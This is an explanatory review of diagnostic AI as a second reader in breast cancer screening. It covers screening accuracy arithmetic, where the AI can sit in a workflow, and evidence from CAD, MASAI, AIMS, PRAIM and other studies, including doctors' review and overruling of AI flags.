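# Diagnostic AI as a second screening test: review by doctors, learning from outcomes, and the evidence needed before it works alone

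## What is a second screening test, and where can an AI stand in one?

Screening means testing a large, mostly healthy group of people who have no symptoms to find those who need further tests. It does not settle a diagnosis. Because a single look misses some disease, many programmes add a second look before deciding whom to call back. That second look can come from another doctor or from diagnostic AI, which is software trained on past cases that takes in a scan or medical record and returns a score for how suspicious it is. Where the software is only advisory, a trained doctor decides what to do with the score.

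Breast screening is the natural place to study AI as a second test, because programmes outside the United States commonly have a second doctor read each scan already. In the United States, usually only one doctor does.

In the UK programme, women from 50 until their 71st birthday are invited every three years for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts that normally consists of four images. Under the official *Breast screening care pathway*, staff repeat any images that are too unclear to read. If the readers find nothing suspicious, the woman returns to the three-year cycle. If they do find something, the programme "recalls" her to an assessment clinic for further tests, sometimes including a biopsy. Only these tests establish whether she has cancer.

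NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that screening in England in 2024/25 covered 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened. For the year before, NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that 68,664 women were referred for further checks and 16,677 cancers were found, so about three in four of the women referred turned out not to have cancer.

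### Two doctors, one scan

In double reading, two trained readers examine every mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision, in a step called arbitration. The details vary by service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a Google system on past mammograms from five UK screening services. At four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. Three services arbitrated only disagreements, while the other two arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged. Between 2.7% and 12.1% of cases went to arbitration, depending on the service.

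Some women get a clear result and then develop cancer before their next screen is due, which is called an interval cancer. According to the NHS guidance *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020), roughly 8 of every 1,000 women screened receive a cancer diagnosis, and around 3 of the rest later have an interval cancer. An interval cancer is not always someone's mistake. Of every 100 that reviewers look back at, 80 left no sign on the earlier mammogram, 13 left a sign that most readers would have missed, and 7 left one that most readers would have caught.

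Of the two standard measures of a test, this affects sensitivity much more than specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Specificity is fairly stable because nearly everyone screened is healthy, however the cancers are counted. Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted. On the guidance's round numbers, a programme that finds 8 cancers and counts all 3 interval cancers as misses has a sensitivity of about 73%. The same programme has a sensitivity of about 93% if it counts only the fifth of interval cancers that were visible in hindsight.

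Kelly and colleagues' results are a real example of how little a sensitivity figure means without its follow-up period. Their AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screen. This fell to 54.1% when they added every cancer found over the following 39 months, including at the next screen. On that longer count, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%.

### Why most alarms are false

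A recalled woman wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that she has cancer. That is the positive predictive value: among people the test flags, the share who have the disease. (The negative predictive value is the matching share for people the test clears.) It depends on how common the disease is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

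In an invented but realistic population of 10,000 people, 60 have cancer. A doctor with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95% flags 45 of the 60, but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, which is 497. So only 45 of the 542 people flagged, or 8.3%, have cancer. The share is this low despite the 95% specificity because healthy people far outnumber people with cancer.

Better sensitivity barely raises the predictive value. A doctor who found all 60 cancers at the same specificity would have a predictive value of 10.8%, whereas keeping sensitivity at 75% and raising specificity from 95% to 98% would give about 18%. Small differences in specificity therefore deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a retrospective study, set the AI's threshold (the score above which it flags a case) to match the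 first reader's sensitivity of 63.7%. Specificity was 97.8% for the reader and 96.5% for the AI. That small gap meant a predictive value of 18.7% for the reader and 12.6% for the AI, and the AI would have recalled 4.0% of women instead of 2.7%.

### The "either" rule and the "both" rule

The doctor in the example now has an AI with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI does equally well on the cancers the doctor found and those the doctor missed.

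One way to combine the doctor and the AI is to recall everyone flagged by either one. The doctor finds 45 cancers and the AI finds 12 (80%) of the 15 the doctor missed, for a total of 57. The AI also flags 472 (5%) of the 9,443 healthy people the doctor cleared, which brings total false alarms to 969.

The opposite rule is to recall patients only if both the doctor and the AI flag them. The AI flags 80% of the 45 cancers the doctor flagged, leaving 36, and 5% of the doctor's 497 false alarms, leaving 25.

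| Rule | Cancers found, of 60 | False alarms | Share of recalls with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 45 | 497 | 8% |
| AI alone | 48 | 497 | 9% |
| Recall if either flags | 57 | 969 | 6% |
| Recall only if both flag | 36 | 25 | 59% |

Neither rule is obviously right. The doctor alone causes about 11 false alarms for each cancer found. The "either" rule finds 12 more cancers but adds about 39 false alarms for each one, which a programme might or might not accept. The "both" rule removes nearly all false alarms but misses 9 cancers that the doctor had spotted.

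This calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false, because a cancer that is faint or hidden on the image is hard for everybody to find. Suppose the AI catches only 6 of the doctor's 15 misses, not 12. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, so it must also find 42 of the doctor's 45. The "either" rule now finds 51 cancers and the "both" rule 42. The two totals always sum to 93 (45 plus 48), so shared errors lower the "either" total and raise the "both" total by the same amount. If the number of false alarms stays the same, the "either" rule now produces about 79 of them for each extra cancer it finds, twice as many as before.

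In the worst case, all 12 of the AI's misses are among the doctor's 15, and the "either" rule finds 48 cancers, no more than the AI alone. In the best case, no misses overlap and it finds all 60. A programme therefore cannot work out how many cancers the pair will find from their two published sensitivities. It also needs the AI's sensitivity on the cancers its own doctors miss, which in this example is 40%, compared with 80% overall.

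False alarms can also overlap, with the opposite effect. If the doctor and the AI had 200 false alarms in common, the "either" rule would cause 794 false alarms instead of 969, and the "both" rule would cause 200 instead of 25.

In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the errors of the first reader and the AI overlapped, but far from completely. Each found 1,301 of 2,041 cancers. If their errors had been independent, an "either" rule would have found about 87% of the cancers. Simulated reading with the AI in the workflow found 76.2%, against 73.9% for the human readers combined. Not all of the gap between 87% and 76.2% comes from shared errors, because a final human decision also removes some correct flags. The first reader did better on cancers that screening had detected (85.3% against the AI's 78.6%), while the AI did better on interval cancers (24.7%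 against 6.9%). One should discount this contrast somewhat, because interval cancers are by definition those that the human process let through, which puts the human readers at a disadvantage.

### What arbitration adds

Arbitration falls between the two rules. In the example with independent errors, the doctor and the AI both recall 36 people with cancer and 25 without. They disagree about 965 others, of whom 21 have cancer. Suppose an arbitrator reviews these 965 and recalls two thirds of those with cancer and a tenth of those without (these rates are invented). The programme then detects 50 cancers and raises 119 false alarms, better on both counts than the doctor alone.

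When the readers share errors, they both flag 42 cancers and disagree on only 9, so the same arbitrator brings the total found to 48. Arbitration reduces the loss, but it cannot find more cancers than the "either" rule because a cancer that neither reader flags never reaches the arbitrator.

Arbitration is difficult because only about one disputed case in 46 is a cancer, so an arbitrator who dismissed them all would be right 98% of the time. Warren, Venton and Young found in 2026 that human arbitrators removed false recalls made by an AI but also overruled it on some cancers it had correctly flagged. The evidence on doctors' review covers this problem.

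### Where the AI can stand

The possible positions differ mainly in how much weight a negative result from the AI carries.

In shadow mode, neither a negative nor a positive AI result affects the patient's care. The AI reads live cases as they come in, but its output goes only to a research team, and the doctors read, arbitrate and decide without it. Kelly and colleagues did this with 9,266 cases from 12 screening sites in London. The AI finished a typical case 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human read came after about two days. The researchers had set the AI's thresholds on older scans, and at those settings it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team changed the thresholds, and in the second period the AI's rates were 6.7% and 10%. If the system had gone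 straight into use, the arbitrators or the assessment clinics would have been the ones to discover the high recall rates.

When used as a safety net, the AI comes after the doctors. Two readers examine the scan and settle any disagreement without seeing the AI's result. If they recall the woman, the AI changes nothing. If they clear her but the AI has flagged the scan, senior readers look again with the suspicious region marked and decide whether to recall her. This is the "either" rule with a human check on the AI's extra flags. Compared with the two readers alone, it can only add to the cancers found, the reading work and the recalls. Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, reported on live use of such an additional reader. Of the extra cancers found, 83.3% were invasive and 47.0% measured 10 millimetres or less,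 so most were not trivial findings.

The AI can also replace the second reader. One doctor and the AI read the scan separately, and a human arbitrator, who may see both opinions, settles disagreements. A negative result from the AI matters in this role because, if the doctor also finds nothing, the woman can go home without a second doctor reading her scan. Kelly and colleagues simulated this change on 115,973 past screens. Before arbitration, the doctor and AI flagged 231 cancers that two doctors had not, while two doctors flagged 40 that the doctor and AI had not. Human reads before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration reads rose by 60.3%. If one arbitration counts as five ordinary reads, total reading time fell by 32.1%. The simulation could show which cancers would reach an arbitrator or a clinic, but not what the arbitrators would have decided, so the gain in detection is closer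 to an upper limit than to a prediction. The service also still needs human second readers for cases the AI cannot process, such as women with breast implants or scans with extra views.

In triage before reading, the AI scores each case first. The score determines how many doctors read the case, typically one for a low score and two for a high one, as in the Swedish MASAI trial. Doctors still make every decision. Whether they see the score is a separate design choice. Some systems display the AI's marks on the image while the doctor is reading, and a doctor who has seen the marks can no longer check them independently.

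In the last position, the AI clears low-risk cases on its own. Doctors read only the examinations it scores as suspicious, and its negative result is final for everyone else. This is already a form of autonomous use, since no doctor looks for a cancer in the low-score group until symptoms appear or the next screening is due. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which this approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports a prospective trial of the same approach.

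*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screens. Compared with double reading by humans, screening with AI had about the same rate of cancer detection (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) and of recalls (ratio 1.00, 0.88 to 1.15). But the studies placed the AI in different positions and also differed in software, country and doctors, so it is hard to tell from these averages how the AI's position affects the results.

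### Seventeen workflows on the same women

A study from Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), gets around this by trying the AI in many positions on one group of women. It followed women who attended routine screening at NHS Grampian between February and October 2023. Of the 17,421 who attended, 10,889 entered the analysis. An IT fault kept the scans of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI's own exclusion rules removed another 1,260.

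Two doctors read every scan as usual, with a third for disagreements, and none of them saw the output of the AI, a commercial product named Mia. They found 106 cancers. The only live use of the AI was as a safety net. It flagged 1,345 women whom the doctors had cleared, and two or three senior readers reviewed each case. They recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. One in five recalls therefore found cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%, but fewer than one in a hundred of the AI's extra flags did. Most dismissals were quick, and the most common reason was that the suspicious area looked the same on an earlier mammogram, which this AI did not take into account.

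Because the researchers had every opinion on record, they could replay the same cases under other rules. They specified seventeen workflows in advance. Two were safety nets, at different thresholds. Five let the AI stand in for the second reader when it agreed with the first, either on any agreement or only when both cleared the woman. The other ten combined a stand-in with a safety net. The main results, relative to ordinary double reading, were these:

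| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety net alone (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI stands in on any agreement, strictest threshold | one fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI stands in only when both clear the woman | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The row above plus the live safety net (the primary workflow) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| Three combinations with stricter thresholds | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

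The effect of the primary workflow is almost exactly the sum of the effects of its two parts. Dropping the second doctor when the first doctor and the AI both clear a woman removes the recalls that only the second doctor would have started, none of which led to a cancer diagnosis in this sample. The safety net then adds nearly as many recalls, for women the AI flags as suspicious, and these find 11 cancers. The number of reads falls by 31% if one arbitrator reviews the extra flags, and by 19% if three do.

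The best combination depends on what a clinic is short of. The primary workflow found the most cancers. The three stricter ones missed one or two of the 11 extra cancers but had roughly 10 to 24 fewer recalls, and they were the only combinations to beat double reading on every measure tested. These differences are too small to rank the workflows. The difference in cancers found rests on one or two women, and the researchers used a lenient test for superiority and did not correct for testing ten combinations. The evidence for differences between types of workflow is much stronger. A safety net alone adds work and recalls, a stand-in alone reduces both but finds no extra cancers, and using them together roughly cancels the drawbacks of each.

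The result may not hold, for several reasons. Losing none of 106 cancers is compatible with a true loss of up to about 3%. Three years of follow-up for interval cancers were not yet available, so nobody could calculate the real sensitivity of the doctors or the AI. Several of the study's authors worked for the vendor, although the university and NHS team ran the analysis in a workspace closed to the company. The replay also assumes that doctors would read as they did before, even if they knew that a machine was the only other reader. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It simulated five pathways and included automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias made workflows with several readers worse, though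 it helped single readers.

The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend using AI in the breast screening programme because it considers the evidence too limited in quality and quantity. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, a follow-up trial planned to start in autumn 2025 will test several AI systems on 660,000 women across the UK.

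## What have trials found when AI and doctors read together?

How doctors respond to diagnostic software becomes clear only when they use it on real patients. American radiologists (doctors who specialise in reading scans) began doing so about 25 years ago, with poor results.

### The first attempt: computer-aided detection

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether any of them needed further tests. In studies of selected mammograms, it had marked a high share of the known cancers. In 2001 fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms involved CAD. The next year Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for using CAD, and by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%.

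Later evidence came from ordinary practice at seven mammography facilities in three US states, which began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. After the switch, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the later period included only 156 cancers, so this could easily be chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after). Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. CAD was good at marking tiny calcium deposits, which often accompany this form.

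The underlying problem was the number of false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD led radiologists to one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and to find it they had to examine and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

Larger studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) found less harm than earlier ones, but still no benefit. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. At the centres that adopted it, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and sensitivity did not change. The data covered 1998 to 2006, when many centres still used film. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports that, across 625,625 digital examinations, CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure or in any group of women. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without.

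In the digital data, 107 radiologists had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have come to trust unmarked images too much, or they may have used CAD for the harder cases. This was also a subgroup analysis with a wide margin of error, so it is weak evidence that CAD did harm. The evidence that CAD did not help is much stronger. By that time, US insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for it.

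An earlier randomised trial in England had a different result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) enrolled 31,057 women at three centres. Most of them had their films read both by a pair of readers and by a single reader using computer-aided detection (CAD). The pair found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198. The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

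This is hard to reconcile with the American results. If a second reader finds cancers that the first misses, and one reader with CAD does as well as two, then CAD should also have helped American radiologists working alone. Readers in the trial may have paid more attention to the marks than radiologists in a busy clinic did. The American studies were also observational, so the women or facilities with CAD may have differed in unmeasured ways. Either way, good results on selected cases, and even a good trial, did not guarantee a benefit in routine use.

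### MASAI: the randomised trial

Newer systems can score a whole examination and also mark suspicious spots. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested triage and detection support together within Sweden's national screening programme. It recruited at four sites in southwest Sweden (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, 2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

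Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two screening groups and later excluded 19. In the control group (52,872 women), two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other group (53,043 women), a commercial AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also gave the radiologists detection support while they read.

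So a radiologist read every scan, and the AI never cleared a woman on its own. For most women, it removed the second radiologist's reading. That change probably missed a few cancers and the AI's detection support probably found some extra ones, but the trial measured only their combined effect, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

In early results from the MASAI trial, the AI group needed 44% less screen reading and had 29% more cancers detected, without more false positives, according to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. When the final results came out, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

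Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the woman. The trial's primary outcome was therefore interval cancers, including any diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
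| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, the least aggressive type | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, since the upper limit of 1.18 was below 1.20.

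The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. AusDoc's headline says AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, and the cancer news site ecancer reports a 12% reduction in the rate of diagnosis in the years after screening. Both treat the middle of a wide range as if it were the finding. The 12% comes from about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11 in a trial of more than 100,000. The lower counts of large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but they involve even fewer women, and Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

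The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but what it means for the women is less clear. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which brings the totals to about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of cancer, yet doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group.

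Without AI, many of those other 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round or later. Finding them a couple of years early may well help the women concerned. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led only to unnecessary treatment, which is known as overdiagnosis. Chance could also explain part of the difference between the groups. The next round would help to separate these explanations, because if the extra cancers were simply found early, the AI group should then have fewer cancers than the control group.

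All three kinds raise the measured sensitivity equally. If the AI group had found only 262 cancers at screening and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 76%. More than half of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest comes from having fewer interval cancers.

Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. This gives little reassurance about overdiagnosis, because in situ cancers rarely cause symptoms and so are rarely found between screens (about 7 in the AI group and 4 in the control group). Sensitivity for them is therefore bound to be high with or without AI.

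The false-alarm result is much better than anything CAD achieved in American practice. Specificity was equal in the two groups, and roughly 790 women in each were recalled but turned out not to have cancer. About 30% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25% in the control group.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other countries. The ASCO Post notes that Swedish women are screened every 18 months to two years, or annually if their risk is high. The UK screens women every three years, which leaves more time for a missed cancer to appear before the next screen. Recall is also rarer in Sweden. The figures above imply that about 2% of women in the trial were called back, about half the rate in the UK screening records that Kelly and colleagues studied. The trial also tested only one AI product, with one rule for choosing the number of readers.

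### AIMS: a strong reader with the wrong threshold

Kelly and colleagues' evaluation of Google's AI is the first of two papers from a UK research programme called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening). It mainly compared the AI with the doctor who had originally read each scan first. The AI had higher sensitivity, flagging 9.33 women with cancer per 1,000 screened compared with the doctor's 7.54, but somewhat lower specificity, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

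Over the 115,973 past screens, the gap amounts to about 208 more cancers found and about 1,030 more false alarms, or five extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Many programmes would accept that trade-off. The paper calls this result "non-inferior specificity", which is a weaker assurance than it sounds because the margin was five percentage points. An AI with a specificity just above 90.2% could in principle have met it while causing about twice as many false alarms as the doctor.

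Many of the extra cancers were diagnosed only later, and flagging them earlier would have helped only if the clinic could then find the tumour. The AI flagged 25.0% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer and 25.1% of those whose cancer appeared at the next screen. Among the flagged interval cancers, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% but the exact spot in only 58.1%, so it located about one in seven of all interval cancers. The clinic might still have found some of the flagged cancers that the AI had not located exactly, since recalled women have further imaging. It might also have failed to confirm some very small cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

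The AI did best with women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, against 11.8% for the first reader, while flagging slightly more cancers (10.0 against 9.19 per 1,000, a difference that could be chance). For women who had attended before, the AI had the higher recall rate, and the overall figures imply about 6.4% against 4.5%. This is probably because the AI, like the one in Aberdeen, did not take earlier mammograms into account, whereas the doctor could use them for women who had been screened before. In the paper, the AI produced fewer false positives only at first screens, although O'Hare credits it with fewer in general in an announcement for Imperial College London, one of the partners in the research.

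In this sample, the researchers replaced most women who had no later mammogram with women who had one, so that the "healthy" labels were well supported. As a result, women who attend irregularly are probably under-represented, and Kelly and colleagues point out that these may include women with less money or poorer access to care. The researchers also added known interval cancers to match each service's reported rate.

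In the shadow-mode study in London, the team wanted the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. They used recall rates because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. Even with the new thresholds, the AI met the target at only one of the two services, where it flagged 6.7% of women and the doctors flagged 4.7%. At the other, the AI still flagged 10%, and the doctors again flagged 4.7%.

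The AI was no worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts in the live study than in the old data. The area under the curve was 0.98 in both, meaning that a randomly chosen cancer had a 98% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. But a given score no longer meant the same thing. The team had set the original thresholds on scans from around 2016, and the live study took place in late 2023 and early 2024. In between, services had brought in newer X-ray machines. Among the past screens, the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one by the same manufacturer. Doctors were also recalling fewer healthy women than before.

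The London figures support little more than this, because they cover about two months and 73 cancers, and recall rates varied a lot from week to week. But the good retrospective results had not indicated a threshold problem this large.

In the companion study on arbitration, arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*).

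### Larger studies without random assignment

The largest group of women came from Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The study followed more than 460,000 women in the national screening programme. For about 261,000 of them, at least one reader used AI. The software labelled clearly unsuspicious scans as normal, and if a radiologist cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious, it prompted the radiologist to look again. With AI, doctors found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

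PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists determined which group each woman was in by choosing whether to open her examination in the AI viewer or their ordinary one. Radiologists who like the software may be better or worse than average at finding cancer, and some might use it mostly for easy scans or mostly for hard ones. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who the readers were and for the AI's own assessment of the scan. This accounts for the most obvious differences, but not for anything else a radiologist noticed before choosing. The study also came out before anyone could count the interval cancers, and some of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the software. PRAIM's result agrees with MASAI's, which adds some support, but being four times the size doesn't make PRAIM the stronger evidence.

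In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI all read the same scans, from about 55,600 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count the cancers each combination of readers had flagged. Two radiologists flagged 250, one radiologist plus the AI flagged 261, the AI alone flagged 246 and all three flagged 269. AuntMinnie reports that replacing one radiologist with the AI also reduced false positives overall.

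Since each woman serves as her own comparison, differences between groups of women cannot explain the result. But the study counted a cancer only if one of the three readers flagged it and the discussion ended in a recall. It left out cancers that all three missed and those that the radiologists decided not to recall after discussion, so 269 is not the true number of cancers, and the study could not measure real sensitivity. The hospital also never ran the service with just one radiologist and an AI. The radiologists knew that every woman had three readers.

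AuntMinnie quotes the senior author, Fredrik Strand, as concluding in 2023 that AI could now assist and replace radiologists' reads in screening. The conclusion about replacement was premature, because neither ScreenTrustCAD nor the early MASAI results had shown what happened to the women who were sent home. The MASAI data on interval cancers were still more than two years away.

The gain differs a good deal between these studies. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI and 1.0 in PRAIM, while replacing a radiologist with the AI in ScreenTrustCAD gained only 0.2. Ng and colleagues, whose AI checked scans after two doctors had finished, estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.6 across three stages of a live rollout. Some of this variation must come from differences in the populations and in how good the doctors already were, but the AI's role matters too. In ScreenTrustCAD,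 the AI had to find more extra cancers than the radiologist it replaced would have found before there was any gain. In the rollout, it could only add to what the doctors had found. Two doctors had just cleared every cancer counted there, so the extra cancers can be credited to the AI with unusual confidence, unless the doctors had become less careful because they knew another check was coming.

### A test outside mammography

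In breast screening, each woman has much the same four images, the question is always whether there is cancer, and a biopsy can usually settle it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested the same advisory arrangement in primary care, where none of this is true. The study was a joint project between OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. A language model, which is software trained on text to produce text, checked the clinician's notes during the visit. It alerted the clinician only when it detected a possible mistake, and the clinician could ignore the alert. In breast screening, this arrangement is called a safety net.

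The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians then checked a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The gain depended on the clinics fitting the tool into the normal course of a visit and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. In the United States, payment for CAD got the software installed but did not make its marks useful.

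Errors judged by reviewers are a less objective outcome than interval cancers, though. The reviewers worked from visit records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent drop in errors could reflect better documentation. Patients' own reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a real benefit could be too small to detect in these reports, but it remains unclear whether fewer errors in the records meant healthier patients.

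## Does the doctor's review catch the AI's mistakes?

In almost every trial of AI-assisted reading, a doctor could overrule the AI. This protects patients only if doctors overrule it in the right cases. They can make a mistake by following the AI when it is wrong (automation bias) or by overruling it when it is correct. Making doctors more sceptical should reduce the first error but will probably increase the second, so the results of a study that measures only one can be misleading.

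### Correct flags that arbitrators dismissed

The best evidence on overruling comes from the second AIMS paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). It compared two ways of reading past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. One used the opinions of the two people who had originally read each scan. The other kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's AI. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers looked at the case afresh and decided whether to recall the woman. Twenty-two readers, all accredited radiologists or specialist radiographers, arbitrated 8,732 cases.

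After exclusions, mostly of scans the AI could not process, 45,602 women remained. Of these, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months: 352 from that screen, 136 between screens (interval cancers) and 235 at the next screening round. The last two groups show whether the AI could have led to an earlier diagnosis. The cancer counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Two human readers, before arbitration | After | One human reader and the AI, before arbitration | After |
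| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Share of women without cancer flagged | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI had flagged 124 of the 371 cancers diagnosed later, compared with 51 for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these totals to 31 and 21, removing most of the AI's advantage. Arbitrators upheld 41% of the human pair's flags on women with these cancers, but only 25% of the flags from the pair that included the AI, perhaps because the extra cancers the AI flagged were fainter.

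Some of the dismissed flags came from the human reader alone, but Warren and colleagues counted 93 cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbitrators dismissed. Of these, 13 were found at that screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. The arbitrators also correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for each cancer they wrongly dismissed. After arbitration, the programme recalled about four healthy women for every woman with cancer. Accepting all the AI flags that the arbitrators rejected would have added recalls at a much worse ratio.

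Overall, the AI pathway was no worse than two human readers on sensitivity or specificity, within a margin of five percentage points. It also cut estimated reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of cases at the first and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the second. After arbitration, however, the AI pathway did not clearly find cancers earlier.

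Not all of the 93 dismissals were failures of judgement. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women. In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious there may have been right about that spot. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also other places, and in four women with more than one cancer, it had marked only one. The clearest failures of review were the remaining 24 women's cases, in which the AI had marked only the cancer and the arbitrators still dismissed it.

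Earlier mammograms probably contributed. About three quarters of the 93 women had one on file, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI pathway. Arbitrators knew that the AI ignored earlier images, and Warren and colleagues suggest that some cancers looked unchanged since the previous screen. Readers also had modest trust in the AI. When 21 of them were surveyed at the end, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" it and one said "very". Only one of the 22 readers had used such a system before, so their habits might change with experience.

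The arbitrators' decisions had no consequences for patients, which may have made it easier to dismiss a case. But this was also true in the human pathway, where the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original process had found. So some of the loss reflects inconsistency between readers that occurs with or without AI.

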